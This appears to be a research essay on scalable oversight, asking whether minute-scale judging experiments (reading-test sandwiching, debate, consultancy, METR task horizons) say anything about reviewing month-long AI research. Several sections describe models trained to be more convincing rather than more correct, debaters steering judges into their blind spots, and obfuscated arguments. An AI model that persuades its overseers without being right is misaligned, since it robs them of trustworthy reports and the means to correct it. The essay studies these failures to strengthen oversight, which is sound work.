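# Extrapolating minute-scale judging experiments to large gaps between people and AI

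## What the short judging experiments are and what they are meant to show

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems effectively once they outperform their supervisors at a task. Supervision here mostly means deciding which of a system's answers are good, so that training can push the system towards more answers like them. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues framed the problem as making good use of limited human oversight, which emphasises people's time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead emphasises people's ability, and considers systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Experiments in which supervisors lack time may be a poor guide to cases where they lack skill, and vice versa.

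*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight method in production. Confidence in these methods therefore rests on theory and small experiments. In a typical experiment, a judge (a person, or a weaker AI standing in for one) gets a few minutes or a few quotations to decide whether an answer is right about a text that a fluent reader could finish in under an hour.

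In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind of answer that scores well. This works while the people can tell good answers from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that people can demonstrate some tasks themselves, and can recognise success at others they could never perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. New methods are needed for tasks where answers can have flaws too subtle for an unaided person to notice, because RLHF then rewards whatever sounds right.

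### Sandwiching

The problem is hard to study for two reasons. First, in 2022, as Bowman and colleagues noted, no AI system broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers had no such system to supervise. Second, nobody can tell whether the judge is right without an independent source of truth. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, observed that people want these methods for questions that lack such a source, since a developer who had one would train on it directly. They suggested starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not.

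Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, turned this into a research programme. Her example was GPT-3, a language model trained on so much text about illness that it might have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, though it tended to write like one of them. She proposed "sandwiching" a model between people who are worse than it at some task and people who are better, then finding a way for the weaker group to reproduce the stronger group's judgements. For example, people who cannot program might supervise a model that writes code, and people who speak only English might use a dictionary to supervise a model that translates into French.

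Under the rules set out by Bowman and colleagues, the non-experts may use the model however they like, but they get no help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. They keep working until they are convinced that the model does the task reliably. The experts then score the result. If the score is poor, the researchers revise the method and run the cycle again. The goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt without an expert check, because no expert would be able to check a system that outperforms them all.

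Julian Michael, who has run several such experiments, argued in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if a method lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence that experts using the same method could get reliable superhuman work out of an AI. Cotra had asked for more, namely an argument or a demonstration that the human effort would not have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each task took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate. A good score in a single sandwiching experiment does not show this.

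### Debate and consultancy

The non-experts need a way to get trustworthy answers from an untrustworthy model. Irving and colleagues proposed one called debate, in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

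Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never compares every possible destination. If both debaters are strong, each raises the best point available, so the one line of argument they follow is evidence about all the lines they didn't.

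In principle, this lets a small amount of judging cover a very large amount of work. Suppose one debater states how many prime numbers lie below some large number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and her opponent names that half. She then splits it in the same way, and so on until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. A range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers needs only about n such steps. Irving and colleagues proved a general version: with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, to quick computations) can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory however long it runs. They called these results analogies. A human judge is not an algorithm, and only experiments can show whether refuting a lie is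 easier than telling one in a given setting.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debating team, who had read a short story. The judges had not read it and saw only the arguments and short verified quotations. They chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. In the debates, they saw an average of 3.5% of the story. With GPT-4 arguing instead of people, judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy, a difference too small to draw a conclusion from.

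Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat if the model is usually right, because the rules force it to argue for falsehoods. Open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chose, has proved hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a pair of studies with human judges, found no overall advantage for its assisted groups over people who only consulted the model. Its researchers knew of no public test in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model.

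The judges in the 2023 debates faced an information gap, meaning they could have followed the reasoning but had not seen the relevant material. A skill gap is harder to bridge, because the judge could not do the reasoning even with all the material, as when a layperson judges a research-level proof. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only privileged access to a text, and thought it unclear how the result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning and persuasion.

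*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) goes some way beyond privileged access, because its debaters had no secret text. Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments before non-expert judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser produced no gain. They were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Much of what they lacked was factual knowledge, such as whether supersonic aircraft ever existed, so even this experiment is only partly about skill.

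### The QuALITY reading test

Many of these experiments use *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, each with four possible answers. The texts are mostly science fiction stories, with some magazine articles and other non-fiction. They run from about 1,500 to 6,000 words, and researchers commonly describe them as stories of about 5,000 words. The question writers read a whole text before writing questions about it.

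Pang and colleagues then sorted the questions by difficulty. For each question, five annotators had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then 5 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. Another three to five annotators read the text with no time limit. A question counted as hard if most of the timed annotators got it wrong and the untimed ones agreed on a single right answer. About half of the questions (3,360) qualified. New readers with unlimited time, voting in groups of three, later scored 93.5% on a sample of the whole set and 89.1% on its hard half.

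These reading questions are practical for oversight research because the right answers are known, and few judges can guess them from general knowledge when the story is fiction. Experimenters can also create a gap between the judge and the AI by hiding the text or shortening the judge's time. The gap is modest, though. Annotators reported taking 50 to 60 minutes to read one text and answer all twenty questions about it, plus three follow-up queries for each question. Even among the hard questions, readers judged that only about a quarter needed a third or more of the text.

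### Five minutes for a story

Bowman and colleagues ran the experiment that best shows what this kind of research can and cannot support. They gave participants five minutes to answer a QuALITY question about a story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could scroll through the story and search it, and in the assisted condition they could also chat with an AI assistant that had the whole story in its input. A second group answered, with no time limit, questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The 100 questions for each condition came at random from a QuALITY or MMLU validation set, so the reading questions were a mixture of easy and hard.

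Participants soon found ways to use an assistant they could not trust. They asked it for verbatim quotations that supported an answer, then looked for them in the story. When it paraphrased, they searched the story for a distinctive term it had used, such as "radium gun", and read the surrounding lines. They found it more reliable on facts than on interpretation, where it tended to make things up. The table gives the accuracy that Bowman and colleagues measured.

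| Who answered | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Model, asked directly | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Model, best setting | 66.9% | 65.6% |
| Person with model | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Four people with model, votes pooled | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 93.5% | 90.0% |

In its best setting, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times, and an automatic scorer picked one of these attempts as the basis for the answer. On the reading task, people alone scored 49%, the model in its best setting 67%, and people using the model 77%. Sandwiching experiments look for this pattern, in which people and the model together do better than either alone. The combined score was still well below the 93.5% that careful readers reach without time pressure.

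These averages cover four people per task, although five took part. The fifth reader scored 89% on QuALITY with no AI at all, in the same five minutes, and Bowman and colleagues left this person out of the results. Their reason was that sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can provide. They could not fully rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with the participant they believed that this was an unusually talented speed-reader. (They dropped a fifth MMLU participant, who had scored 84% unaided, on the same grounds.)

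If the 89% is genuine, it is perhaps the most informative number in the study. By reading faster, one person working alone did better than the four assisted participants did with their votes pooled, and came within a few points of readers with unlimited time. The gap that the assistant helped to bridge was therefore within the ordinary range of human ability, whereas even a gifted reader could not get through months of expert work in five minutes.

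Bowman and colleagues did not think their results showed that the method would be good enough for more capable systems. They acknowledged that dropping the two strongest participants made it harder to observe cases where the assistant was no help. Because they told participants the right answer after every question, the experiment also left out a central difficulty of real oversight, knowing when a method has become reliable enough to trust. The questions were unambiguous and had four options, a format common on the web and so partly familiar to the model from training, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike anything in training. The researchers also did not fine-tune the model on what participants learned, or try to draw out knowledge that it had but did not give when asked.

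They still worried about confident errors. On the 89 reading questions where the pooled vote reached maximum confidence, it was wrong about one time in eight. In one MMLU example, the question was which style of leadership had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The assistant firmly rejected the correct answer, authoritarian leadership, and the participant, who had no story to search as in the reading task, went along with it.

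These experiments used a 2022 model with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, which got a third of the reading questions wrong even at its best. In the cases people care about, a reviewer may have an afternoon to decide whether to trust AI research that would have taken an expert months, or may face a chain of reasoning that no person could have produced. It is unclear what a gain of ten points on short stories implies for those cases. Irving and Askell gave one reason for caution before the experiments began. They suspected that debate might have a threshold, helping judges above a certain level of ability and amplifying the errors of those below it, and that the threshold might differ widely from one question to another. They called this only an intuition, but if it is right, success on a five-minute reading task does not show where the threshold lies for months of expert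 work.

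## Measuring how large the gap is

Anyone who applies the result of a short experiment to months of work has to say how much larger the gap is there. The short experiment is the source experiment, and the larger gap is the target case. A judge can be behind an AI in time, material seen or skill. Each needs its own scale, because a judge may be far behind in one and level in another.

### Time

The time ratio is the time a competent person needs to do the task unaided, divided by the time the judge has. In the reading experiment by Bowman and colleagues, a story took 15 to 30 minutes to read and participants had five minutes, so the ratio was between 3 and 6.

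A month of expert work, at four weeks of 40 hours, is 160 hours or 9,600 minutes, which is 1,920 times the same five minutes. That ratio is 320 times the reading experiment's upper figure of 6, a difference of more than eight doublings.

Few people would approve a month's work in five minutes, but even a four-hour review leaves a ratio of 40 between the time spent working and the time spent reviewing. Keeping the ratio at 6 would take about 27 hours of review, or more than three working days, and keeping it at 3 would take 53 hours.

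| Time a person needs for the task | Ratio with 5 minutes to judge | Ratio with 4 hours to judge | Judging time at a ratio of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (one story) | 6 | below 1 | 5 minutes |
| 3 hours | 36 | below 1 | 30 minutes |
| 40 hours (a week) | 480 | 10 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 160 hours (a month) | 1,920 | 40 | about 27 hours |
| 480 hours (three months) | 5,760 | 120 | 80 hours |

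Below a ratio of 1, the judge has time to do the task from scratch, so there is no time gap. We can't determine from this arithmetic whether a judge with 27 hours for a month's work would do as well as one with five minutes for a story.

The ratio's numerator depends on who counts as a competent person. For the speed-reader whom Bowman and colleagues left out of their averages, five minutes was nearly enough to do the task, so the ratio was close to 1. The same problem arises on longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert, which is the quantity the numerator requires. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. These people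 start without knowing the project, as a new hire would, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work would take someone already familiar with it.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that METR's estimates of AI ability would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. An error of that size in the 160-hour figure would put the ratio of 1,920 anywhere from about 830 to 4,400. The ratio is therefore reliable only to within an order of magnitude, which is enough to distinguish 6 from 1,920.

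The total length of a piece of work is also a meaningful measure only if its parts depend on one another. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If a month's work consisted of 160 unrelated one-hour jobs, a judge who spent five minutes on each would face a ratio of 12 and finish in under 14 hours. Comparing the whole month with five minutes would give a ratio of 1,920, which would greatly exaggerate the difficulty.

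Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't necessarily add the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined the results of 26 AIs on 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person about 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute ones is therefore much easier for an AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both steps multiply the length by ten.

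The reading experiment gave judges five minutes and used stories that take up to half an hour to read, so it falls inside that flat stretch. Fithian's result is about how hard software tasks are for AIs to do, and the same may not hold for judging. But if difficulty for human judges follows a similar curve, an experiment confined to the first half-hour would miss the part where judging gets hard.

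### Material

The judge in the reading experiment could open the whole story, but judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues saw, on average, the equivalent of about 175 words of a 5,000-word text.

An AI project that runs for months leaves behind many versions of its code, experiment logs, abandoned attempts, notes and a final write-up. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of work produces a million words, the length of 200 stories. At the speed people read the stories, one month's record would take 50 to 100 hours to read, and a reviewer with an afternoon would see between 4% and 8% of it.

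This is a larger share than the debate judges had, but it amounts to at least 40,000 words, compared with 175 for them. It is unclear whether the share or the word count matters more. A judge can manage with very little of the record if one passage is decisive and someone finds it, but the unread 92% matters if the judge needs to know that nothing in the record contradicts the conclusion.

The stories are easier in this respect because most questions about them depend on only part of the text. The conclusion of a research project may depend on a choice made in the first week and on everything built on it since. The amount of the record that the answer depends on would therefore measure the material gap better than total length, though that amount is hard to know before someone has checked.

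Length is also a poor guide to checking time. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, observe that a brief AI response may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. The time depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence is available, what the reader already knows and the consequences of relying on it. They use "verification debt" to mean the checking that people put off while building on unchecked results, and argue that this debt generally becomes harder to clear as more claims depend on one another.

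Mathematics has examples of both extremes. When an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step, however long the proof is. People still have to confirm that the formal statement says what they meant, but it may be only a few lines long. Without such a check, AI can produce more proofs than people can review. Celik and Al-Hashimi describe mathematicians who were still working through OpenAI's long manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids, when the company released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts a month later, on 372 families of problems. The results had reached different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

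The length of the record also doesn't always match the time a person would have needed. METR reports that AI agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer steps and often write code in one go. An AI may therefore leave only a short record of work that would take a person a week. A short record is easier for a reviewer to read in full, but it may leave out the false starts that would have shown how the AI arrived at its result.

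### Skill

The reading experiments cannot measure a skill gap, because a careful reader of a short story is already an expert on it. The best-known measurement of such a gap comes from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, built partly for research on scalable oversight.

Rein and colleagues had specialists write the questions and paid them bonuses for those that other specialists answered correctly and non-experts got wrong. The experts who answered the questions held or were studying for doctorates in the relevant field. The non-experts had comparable training in a different field, so a physicist might face a question in organic chemistry. The non-experts could use the web freely, apart from AI assistants, and spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average.

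The non-experts scored 34% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The experts scored 65%, or 74% when Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes that the experts later recognised. So with half an hour and full web access, highly educated people got less than a quarter of the way from guessing to the experts' level.

The fraction of the distance from guessing to expert accuracy that a judge covers without time pressure is a workable measure of skill. On the reading questions it is 1, because ordinary readers with unlimited time set the expert standard. On the exam questions that Bowman and colleagues also used, unaided participants covered about half the distance. They had no time limit but nothing to look things up in, so their shortfall reflects both missing skill and missing reference material. GPQA separates the two better, because its non-experts could look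 up whatever they liked but mostly could not use what they found.

Rein and colleagues rewarded GPQA's question writers for questions that people outside the field would get wrong, so the scores show that such questions exist but are weak evidence of how common they are. Experts in the field missed a quarter to a third of the questions, so even the standard for assessing judges is uncertain at this level. The best AI system in the study, based on GPT-4, scored 39%, but later models have overtaken the experts.

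Half an hour is also a short time in which to learn chemistry. With two years of study, many of the non-experts would presumably have closed most of the gap, so time can make up for a lack of skill, but it takes a lot of time. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that a claim an expert can assess in minutes may take a novice days, or may be beyond a researcher from another field altogether. The time ratio understates the problem for a judge who lacks the expertise. If an expert needs three hours for a task and the judge has thirty minutes, the ratio is 6, as in the reading experiment, but using it assumes that the judge could do the task in three hours.

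The time ratio has no numerator when no person could produce the reasoning, because there is no one to time. There is also no expert score to compare with the judge's. Researchers can only approach this case by studying progressively wider skill gaps between people, or between a weak AI and a strong one.

### How long the tasks are that AI does now

Time is the easiest scale to measure current systems on, because METR has measured AI ability this way since March 2025. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model has an even chance of completing. This describes how hard the task is, not how long the AI runs.

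In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the interval was wide because there were few very long tasks, and people had more often guessed than measured how long those take. The suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

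METR then extended the suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, reports results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a 40-hour week to a 160-hour month takes two doublings, so if the trend holds, models will reach month-long tasks of this kind around the middle of 2027, and the time ratio for a judge with a fixed time allowance will double every 3.6 months until then.

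The long end of this scale is uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The growth rate seems more reliable. ErnestScribbler found, on the older data, that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons changed a good deal.

A larger reservation for oversight is that METR built its original suite from self-contained software problems with clear criteria that a computer can score, and these tasks need a human judge least. The new suite also has some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, they designed AI evaluations for METR's own researchers to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of these evaluations useful, and that models also fell short of people at scoring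 philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. On this kind of work the judges were still more skilled than the models, so the gap they faced was mostly one of time.

Figures from inside the AI companies point to shorter tasks than the week METR reports. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved checking on a model's training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

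The technology writer Ramez Naam took such data as evidence against forecasts that rely on METR's chart. He estimated that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time in real work would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted a general index of benchmark scores to METR's scale and got estimates 33 and 41 times longer for the same models. Part of the difference comes from measuring different things. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that performance drops when people grade the result as a whole.

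The task length that matters for a reviewer is that of the tasks people actually delegate, including those the AI gets wrong. A research task of two to four hours, reviewed in half an hour, has a time ratio of 4 to 8. This is close to the ratio in the reading experiment, so judged by time alone, much of the research people delegate today doesn't require a long extrapolation. But at a 46% success rate, more than half of the attempts fail, and the reviewer has to catch the failures that look finished. A week-long task needs nearly seven hours of review to keep the ratio at 6, and few organisations are likely to spend that long on every result when an agent can produce several in a day.

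### Five cases on the three scales

The table compares two source experiments with three target cases. The review times in the target cases and the size of the month's record are assumptions for illustration.

| Case | Time ratio | Material | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading question, five minutes (Bowman and colleagues) | 3 to 6 | About 5,000 words, all open to the judge | No shortfall: ordinary readers set the standard |
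| GPQA question, non-experts (Rein and colleagues) | No time pressure; over 30 minutes spent | The whole web | Less than a quarter of the way from guessing to expert |
| Research task of two to four hours, half-hour review | 4 to 8 | The code and results of one task | Small if the reviewer works in the same area |
| Month of AI research, four-hour review | 40 | Perhaps a million words, of which the judge reads 4% to 8% | Varies; large outside the reviewer's own field |
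| Reasoning no person could produce | Undefined | Possibly all on the page | No human expert to compare with |

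## Stating what the extrapolation assumes

We can't use an accuracy of 77% on five-minute reading questions to predict accuracy on a month of research without stating how accuracy depends on the size of the gap. Let b be the judge's time, w the time the work takes a competent person, and A(b, w) the share of questions a judge gets right with a given kind of assistance. Bowman and colleagues measured A only at b = 5 minutes and w between 15 and 30 minutes.

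This notation holds everything else fixed, including the judge's skill, the subject and the quality of the assistant. Theoretical work often simplifies in a similar way. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assigns one capability number to the judge and one to each AI adviser, and assumes that accuracy rises with that number. This assumption ranks the parties but doesn't specify the shape of the increase, so it isn't enough to calculate how accurate a judge will be when the adviser is much stronger.

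### Three forms of scale invariance

Scale invariance is the claim that a result found at a small gap holds at a large one. It can take three forms:

- The fixed-time form: accuracy holds while the judge's time stays at a few minutes and the work gets longer. The debate about counting primes has this property in theory, since the judge tests a single number for primality however wide the range is.
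- The ratio form: accuracy depends only on w/b, so the judge's time has to grow in proportion to the work.
- The curve form: accuracy changes smoothly as the gap widens, so researchers can fit a curve to short experiments and continue it to long ones.

Consider, as an example, a task that would take an expert a month, with a four-option question about its result. The curve form needs at least two measurements, so the example includes a hypothetical second reading experiment that found 74% accuracy at a ratio of 12. If the decline followed a straight line, accuracy would then fall by 3 points each time the ratio doubled. The table shows each form's predictions for three lengths of review.

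| Form | 5 minutes | 4 hours | 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 77% | At least 77%, if extra time does no harm | At least 77%, if extra time does no harm |
| Ratio | No prediction: nobody has measured a ratio of 1,920 | No prediction: nobody has measured a ratio of 40 | 77% |
| Curve, losing 3 points per doubling | 52% | 69% | 77% |

A manager who approves the month's work after five minutes because of the 77% result is relying on the fixed-time form. Under the ratio form, reaching 77% would take 320 times as much judging time.

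The fixed-time and ratio forms can't both be exactly true unless accuracy is the same at every gap. If lengthening the work never changes accuracy, and accuracy depends only on the ratio, then changing the ratio can't change accuracy either. But accuracy does change for people working alone, who scored 49% on the stories in five minutes and 93.5% with no time limit.

The ratio form also predicts that people who spend a month on a month-long project will get it right as often as people who spend half an hour on a story, since in both cases the ratio is 1 and the judge has time to do the task. That seems doubtful, because experts disagree about the results of long projects far more than readers disagree about a plot.

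The curve form's prediction depends heavily on small measurement errors, even though the form looks the most cautious. With 400 questions at each ratio, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the supposed drop. That error grows to 25 points over the eight or so doublings between ratios of 6 and 1,920. The prediction for a five-minute review therefore ranges from 27%, hardly better than guessing, to 77%, which is no loss. This range allows only for sampling error, and a straight line may be the wrong shape.

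Researchers can test each form on tasks of moderate length. For the fixed-time form, they would keep judging time at five minutes and lengthen the task. For the ratio form, they would lengthen both in proportion, giving judges 30 minutes for a three-hour task and just under seven hours for a week's work. For the curve form, they would fit the curve on short tasks and publish its prediction for a longer one before measuring the result. Some evidence already counts against expecting a flat line. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, under every protocol tested.

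### What else has to hold

All three forms assume that the judge, the question and the AI each stay the same kind of thing at both ends of the extrapolation. The extrapolation also depends on five other assumptions.

**The extrapolation assumes that an information gap behaves like a skill gap.** A judge who hasn't read a story lacks only the text, which a quotation can supply. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives the example of someone who can read all of an AI's code but may still be unable to tell whether it will run. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) notes that debate had improved accuracy when the debaters had more information than the judges, but that this had not yet carried over to experiments with little or no such difference. Carro and colleagues, whose debaters had no secret text, call their stand-in for a capability gap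 imperfect. It rests on the judges' lack of expertise, the models' benchmark scores, and the judges' accuracy before the debate.

Judges can also know more than the models in some areas. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed earlier successes with simple protocols and concluded that the judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. An experiment can separate skill from information by letting judges look up whatever they like, as GPQA did, and can then measure whether assistance still helps.

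**The extrapolation assumes that someone can show the judge the decisive evidence in a form the judge can check.** A short passage often settles a question about a story. But Buhl and colleagues point out that people may know some truths only through heuristics they learned from many examples, and that research taste may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument. An experienced researcher who thinks a line of work is a dead end may be right and still have nothing to show a judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the judgement that a new AI system is safe, which may depend on a whole body of research. Asking an AI to pick out the few key papers shortens the reading, but the judge then has to trust the AI's choice. Researchers could test the assumption by asking experts who know the answer for the shortest extract that would convince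 a sceptical colleague, and recording how often such an extract exists as the tasks get longer.

The extrapolation assumes that judges behave the same way in short and long sittings. Someone judging for five minutes can keep the whole question in mind. A 27-hour review takes most of a working week, so the reviewer has to rely on notes, and may settle on a view on Monday and spend the remaining days defending it. Reviewers outside experiments also have a queue of other work to review. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce so much research that people feel pressure to review it quickly, and so catch fewer mistakes. Researchers could test the assumption by planting known errors throughout a long record and comparing how many of the errors reviewers catch in the first hour and in the twentieth, with a short queue and with a long one.

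**Errors stay local.** If a judge gets one reading question wrong, the error affects only that question. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. To put numbers on their example, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers fail independently, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that they all mislead is 20%. A judge who checked each paper separately and found no fault would not know which case applied.

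Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage through how a company deploys the AI. Their safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting) covers research tasks worth 5 to 15 days of human labour. The AI works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that individually harmless errors might add up to something harmful, and that catching these may take other methods. An experiment could change one early result in a finished project, then count how many later conclusions depend on it and how many judges of those conclusions trace the fault back to it.

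**The extrapolation assumes that the AI's arguments are no better tailored to the judge than those in the experiment.** The assistant in the reading experiment was not trained against its particular judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) studies a model trained against an AI judge that has no reference answer. The model's answers became more convincing but not more correct, and a larger or more varied set of judges did not fix this. The paper proposes that the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's. This is hard to apply to long work, because a reviewer with four hours can't first produce a result that takes a month. The evidence comes from a setting like consultancy, and an opposing debater might expose the errors.

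A judge who is usually right can still do badly on the questions that a trained debater chooses. UK AISI's follow-up to the safety case, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts by assuming that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions. Suppose ε is 1% of the questions people ordinarily meet. Debaters who train for long enough may steer every argument towards unusual questions that fall almost entirely inside that 1%, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time.

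The post proposes letting the debater who attacks a claim overwrite up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers, so the claim survives only if the argument for it can withstand that many errors. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes answer more accurately, which gives some idea of ε if one also knows which questions to sample. To check the arguments themselves, researchers can train an AI against human judges and track whether the share of judges it convinces rises faster than the share of its answers that are right.

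### Whether oversight is only a matter of cost

A judge who is wrong after five minutes might be right after a week. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the central case. People would understand any particular action an AI takes if they investigated it for long enough, but the AI takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each. For example, if an agent fixes a bug and submits the change for approval, the reviewer can read the code, the tests and the whole record of what the agent did. The reviewer only needs to know how good this fix is, not what the best possible fix would be.

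Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early transformative systems that aren't much smarter than people, and finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape a review that used the project's whole budget, but very plausible that it would escape the review a project actually pays for. Scalable oversight then means getting better judgements for the same human time.

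In the notation above, this view is that for any w there is some b at which A is high enough. It makes the ratio form a natural first guess but doesn't establish it, because the time required could grow faster or slower than the work. It also counts against the fixed-time form, because if the budget determines how subtle a problem reviewers can catch, reviewers with five minutes will probably catch less in a month's work than in a story.

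At 27 hours each, reviewing 100 month-long results per quarter would occupy between five and six full-time reviewers, which a large company can afford. Reviewing a thousand would occupy more than 55. Shlegeris suggests that, if stronger models learn more from each judgement, developers may do best with far fewer and much more expensive judgements than they use now. He also calls for research on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it, for example when people audit code for hidden backdoors.

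Shlegeris concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions. If checking an action would cost more than the whole project, "we can't afford it" and "we could never do it" mean the same thing in practice. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, endorsed the quantitative account in a comment, but said that non-quantitative problems return with obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find in a practical amount of time.

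Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which goes further. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a method for aligning a superintelligent system might rely on concepts foreign to human thought, or on patterns an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. People might then be unable to follow the argument at all, and so unable to identify its errors. In that case A levels off below an acceptable value however large b becomes.

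Extra time can also fail to help with questions people can understand. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, despite the lack of evidence for it. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They had decades to work on the question but lacked a decisive experiment and a better theory.

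Another part of the dispute is whether people can at least recognise the questions they can't judge. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. Commenting on the online version, Wei Dai worried that debate would raise kinds of question judges had never considered, and that they would either answer in confusion or need slow philosophical reasoning.

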